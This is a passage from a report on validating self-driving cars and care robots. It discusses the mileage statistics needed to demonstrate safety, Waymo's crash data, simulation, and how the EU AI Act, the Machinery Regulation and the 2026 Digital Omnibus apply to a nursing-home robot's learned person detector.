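Less serious events are more common, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show how often it has them. By the same method, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate no higher than the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. A fleet needs more miles where roads are safer. If the death rate for human drivers were half the American rate, a fleet would need 550 million miles without a death to show that its own rate was no higher.

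The calculation also assumes the car stays the same, so if developers retrain the policy, someone has to judge how much the old miles still count.

### What current mileage shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure for a record without deaths, but Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the fleet has such a record.

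The combined figure for serious and fatal injuries is strong evidence on its own. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with such injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably no more than about 15% of the human rate. The count may be slightly low because Waymo couldn't always get the police report it needed to classify a crash.

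The company also publishes figures that bear on Principle 6. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault.

| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

None of these groups did worse with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. But the comparison is with average drivers, whereas the British standard is a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo has so many fewer serious crashes than average drivers that it would probably do better than careful drivers too. This is much less clear for rear-end crashes, although the count includes those in which another driver ran into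 the taxi.

The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the American regulator, and the method has passed peer review. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles up to 2024. The study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

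None of this mileage was driven in Britain. Waymo's data also includes no appreciable snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the fleet drives only on urban roads mapped in advance. Under Principle 10, a comparison with American drivers on American streets would carry limited weight.

### Why rare ethical conflicts are harder still

Suppose that about once every 10 million miles, a self-driving car meets a conflict in which every option endangers somebody. To show with 95% confidence that the car chooses wrongly in at most 10% of these conflicts, testers would need to observe about 30 conflicts without a wrong choice, which would take about 300 million miles of driving. For a limit of 1%, they would need about 3 billion miles. A fleet with Waymo's mileage would have met only about 27 such conflicts.

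Even that holds only if all conflicts are alike. A policy that responds correctly to a cyclist may still respond badly to a child on a scooter, so testers would need about 30 examples of each kind of conflict.

Crash statistics also record injuries, not choices. If a car wrongly shifts a danger from its passengers to a cyclist, and the cyclist has a 5% chance of injury, about 19 in 20 of these wrong choices will not appear in the statistics. People also have to agree on which choices are wrong before anyone can count them.

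### What simulation and monitoring add

In a simulator, engineers can create 3,000 conflicts in which a child runs out while a cyclist is approaching, varying the speeds, distances and light each time. If the car makes no wrong choice, its error rate in conflicts of this kind is probably below 0.1%. At a rate of one conflict per 10 million miles, that means fewer than one wrong choice in 10 billion miles. Testers would need 30 billion miles on the road to show this directly.

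Testing cars on simulated conflicts works only if those conflicts resemble real ones. A simulated cyclist may always ride straight on, for example, when a real one might swerve. Simulation also can't include situations that nobody has thought of. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and scenario tests alongside road driving, but warn that some uncertainty will remain until the cars are in public use. They therefore suggest pilot schemes and rules that regulators can revise as they learn.

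The Act provides for this kind of revision. The minister must monitor the cars' performance, publish a report every year and investigate incidents. After a single traffic infraction, the minister can suspend a car's authorisation or fine the company responsible. The minister can also tighten the Statement, and a revised version takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects.

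Monitoring can supply data that a simulator lacks, such as how often conflicts occur and how real people behave in them. This data will accumulate slowly at first, because a fleet of 100 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would meet one such conflict every two years.

Regulators could learn faster from common events, such as passing a cyclist with too little space. If this happened once in 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 5 million miles a year would produce 5,000 examples annually, enough to measure the rate to within about 3%. Regulators would still need evidence that a policy which gives cyclists enough room in ordinary traffic also treats them properly when a child runs into the road.

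## European law on AI in products

In the European Union (EU), a manufacturer can sell a robot that works indoors without a minister's authorisation, but must first check it against a list of legal requirements. An independent organisation must also check some of the riskier kinds. Two laws matter most when the machine has a learned policy. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI in general, while the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers machines. The EU amended both in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

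Suppose a company wants to sell a robot that brings meals and clean linen to nursing home residents. The robot drives itself, and a neural network detects people in the camera images and stops the wheels when somebody is too close. The company trains the network before the sale, and the network doesn't learn while the robot is in use.

### When the AI Act makes the robot high-risk

Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recognising emotions or assessing people for public benefits. It can also be high-risk because of its place in a product. Article 6(1) sets two conditions for this:

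1. The system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product.
2. That law requires an independent body to assess the product.

The Omnibus clarified that a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or assistance doesn't qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. The robot's detector clearly qualifies, but software that picks the quickest corridor probably doesn't, as long as the detector prevents collisions.

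Software that decides whether to enter a bathroom while a resident is undressing probably doesn't qualify as high-risk, because a mistake would harm the resident's dignity rather than their health. Parts of a learned ethical policy that deal with harms other than injury could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

If the robot has Wi-Fi, it must also comply with the law on radio equipment. But under the Omnibus, a product doesn't become high-risk just because it needs an independent assessment for matters such as radio interference. Whether the detector is high-risk therefore depends on machinery law.

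### Does a finished network count as "self-evolving"?

Six categories of machinery must undergo independent assessment, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components and built-in safety systems that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

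Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define this phrase, and argues that the phrase covers most components based on machine learning, even if they stop learning before sale, because training makes their behaviour complex and hard to predict. As a certification company, Intertek stands to gain from a broad reading, but the Regulation gives this one some support. The Regulation's reasons for putting a category on the compulsory list include a lack of standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks. Both apply to a trained network whether or not it keeps learning.

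Other wording supports the opposite reading. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That phrase describes a machine whose behaviour changes after sale, and this robot's does not. The table shows what depends on which reading is correct.

| How the company supplies the detector | If a finished network counts as self-evolving | If it doesn't |
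|---|---|---|
| As a separate product | An independent body must assess it | The manufacturer can assess it alone, but only by following official standards for such detectors that cover every relevant requirement |
| Built into the robot | An independent body must assess the detector, but not the rest of the robot | The manufacturer can assess the whole robot alone |

Under the narrow reading, no third party has to check a built-in detector, and Article 6(1) of the AI Act doesn't make it high-risk. A network with serious blind spots could then be used in a nursing home after only the manufacturer had checked it. A cautious manufacturer would probably follow the broad reading until the European Commission or a court settles the question.

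### How the Omnibus changed the two laws

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. If a product comes under a law in Section A, such as the one on medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to its AI. If the law is in Section B, most of the Act doesn't apply, and the requirements reach the product through the rules for its industry, as with EASA's proposals for aviation.

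The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The only parts of the Act that now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery are Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real conditions, and some amending and final provisions. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts unless Parliament or the Council objects. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

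The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules would have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
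| AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI requirements for machinery | – | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Because of the delay, for up to 18 months from January 2027, a manufacturer may have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour but not the AI Act's requirements on data or accuracy.

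A robot that its maker intends to treat or monitor an illness would probably be a medical device, which keeps it in Section A. The organisation that assesses the device would then also assess its AI. If the maker had lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before August 2028, the maker could keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until its design changed significantly. The Omnibus doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a significant change.

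### What the high-risk articles require

The Commission's rules for machinery must reflect the AI Act's main requirements. The last column gives examples for the care robot.

| Article | What the manufacturer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify, reduce and keep reviewing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | Set the largest share of people the detector may miss |
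| 10. Data | Train and test on relevant and sufficiently representative data | Include people in wheelchairs and people lying on the floor |
| 11. Documentation | Write a technical file that demonstrates compliance | Describe the detector's design, training and tests |
| 12. Logging | Make the system record events automatically throughout its life | Record each stop and each camera fault |
| 13. Transparency | Enable the organisation that uses the system to interpret its output, and explain its limits | Warn the home that the detector works less well in dim corridors |
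| 14. Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Give staff a stop button and show them when to use it |
| 15. Accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy | State the measured miss rate |

The Act gives no figure for any of these. If the manufacturer decides that missing one person in 100 is acceptable and measures a rate of one in 200, the robot meets the manufacturer's threshold. An assessor can still object that the threshold is too lax for frail residents, but has no stricter figure in the Act to cite.

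The Commission must also carry over the duties to run a quality management system, keep logs, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. Its list leaves out Article 26, which obliges an organisation using a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it. The robot may therefore have a well-designed stop button, but these rules don't oblige the home to train anyone to use it.

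### What the Machinery Regulation adds

Some requirements in the Machinery Regulation are much more specific. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect any person, animal or obstacle nearby that could create a risk. A nursing home can't fence off its corridors, so a robot that works in them must be able to detect these risks.

Where relevant, such a machine must also have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the robot must not work while the function is off. The function must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations. This has the same weakness as EASA's remote oversight, because the robot may send no alert if the detector fails to recognise a resident lying on the floor.

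For machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the Regulation adds further rules:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The machine must record data about the decisions of its safety software, and somebody must keep that data for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

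The manufacturer keeps the decision data only to prove compliance when a national authority asks for it. This rule gives the family of an injured resident no access to the data. The Regulation also does not require the data to include reasons, which the draft of IEEE 7001 reserved for its higher levels.

The duty to explain planned actions is unusual because it applies before the robot acts. It is owed only to "operators", meaning the people who install, run, maintain, clean or move the machine. That includes a nurse who sends the robot to a room but not a resident who meets it in the corridor. The Regulation sets no test of whether the stated reason is faithful.

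### The evidence a notified body sees

The independent organisations that assess products are called notified bodies, because national governments notify the Commission of them. A manufacturer whose detector needs an independent assessment can choose among three procedures. In the first, a notified body examines the design as a type, and the manufacturer then confirms that each robot matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. In the third, it examines each robot separately.

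The Machinery Regulation lists what the technical file must contain. For the care robot, this would include:

- the risk assessment and the measures taken against each hazard
- the results of calculations, tests, inspections and examinations
- the standards or other technical specifications the manufacturer followed
- where appropriate, a description of the system's abilities and limits, its data, and how the developers built, tested and validated it.

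The file must also contain the source code or programming logic of the safety software, in case a national authority needs it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as text in a programming language that people can understand, which describes a hand-written braking rule but not a neural network's weights.

Neither law specifies which tests a notified body must accept or how many a manufacturer must run. If the detector recognised every person in 3,000 independent test scenes, it could still miss one person in 1,000, by the same statistics as for a clean driving record. At that rate, a robot that passed 200 people a day would miss somebody about every five days. A notified body would have to decide whether other evidence, such as a second sensor that stops the robot on contact, made that miss rate acceptable.

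There is also little practice to learn from, because manufacturers don't have to use these procedures until January 2027. Article 60a could help them gather evidence earlier. It lets EU countries allow manufacturers to test AI-enabled machines in real conditions before selling them, under a plan agreed with a national authority. A manufacturer could use such a trial to find out how often residents do something that the test scenes left out.

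Notified bodies may lack experience with learned systems. Under the AI Act, a body that applies to assess AI must state which types it covers, and the Omnibus includes a code for systems that "learn from their environment", which would suit reinforcement learning. But machinery is no longer in the part of the Act that uses these codes, so a body that assesses robots needs only the general technical competence that the Machinery Regulation requires.

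### What the law leaves to standards

Both laws rely on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested, to turn words like "appropriate" into technical detail. Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the requirements that the standard covers. This can save a manufacturer from justifying every choice of test, although a detector that counts as self-evolving would still need assessment by a notified body.

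In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still described the AI standards as delayed. As a temporary solution, they let machinery manufacturers rely on the standards written for the AI Act until machinery has AI standards of its own. This helps only once the AI Act standards are ready.

The international ISO/IEC 22440 series deals more directly with the care robot's detector, because it covers the use of AI in functions that keep a machine safe (functional safety). It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and was still in draft in 2025. Publication by ISO and IEC would not create a presumption of compliance in the EU, but a manufacturer could still cite the series in the technical file, which may include specifications other than harmonised standards.

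### Who has a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but only when all these conditions hold:

1. An organisation using an AI system has made a decision about the person.
2. It based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
3. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
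4. The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

A resident can't use Article 86 to find out why the robot blocked her way. The detector is not an Annex III system, and nobody at the home made a decision based on its output. Article 86 is also not among the articles that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery.

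The robot could still contribute to a decision that Article 86 covers. Suppose a public authority used an AI system to score residents' mobility from the robot's recordings, then reduced one resident's hours of care because of her score. She could ask the authority what part the score played and what else it considered, but the authority would not have to show how the system calculated the score. Article 86 already applies formally, but the rules that classify such systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so she probably couldn't rely on it before then.

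### Whether the law requires proof or ethics

Neither law requires a formal proof. Under the Machinery Regulation, errors in a control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", which testing could not establish if the rule were read literally. But where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. Test results are therefore enough in principle, though a manufacturer may also offer a proof as evidence.

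A manufacturer could reasonably prove that a robot obeys the ban on leaving the defined movement space. Engineers can write the space as coordinates on a floor plan, add a shield that blocks any move across the boundary, and use a model checker to verify the shield. The proof would hold only if the robot's estimate of its own position is accurate.

The Regulation contains no ethical property as precise as this. It requires some autonomous machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", and manufacturers must take account of the psychological stress that contact with a machine can cause. A robot that regularly frightened residents could breach these rules, but they don't determine which resident it should go to first if two call for help at once.

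The AI Act goes further, because its risk management covers fundamental rights such as privacy. It still requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce those risks, and doesn't define how the system must behave. Machinery law may adopt a narrower version of this duty. The Omnibus requires the Commission to reflect the Act's requirements and keep a consistent level of protection, but to do so by adding "health and safety requirements". The Commission's wording of these will determine whether the maker of a high-risk care robot must also consider a resident's privacy in the bathroom.
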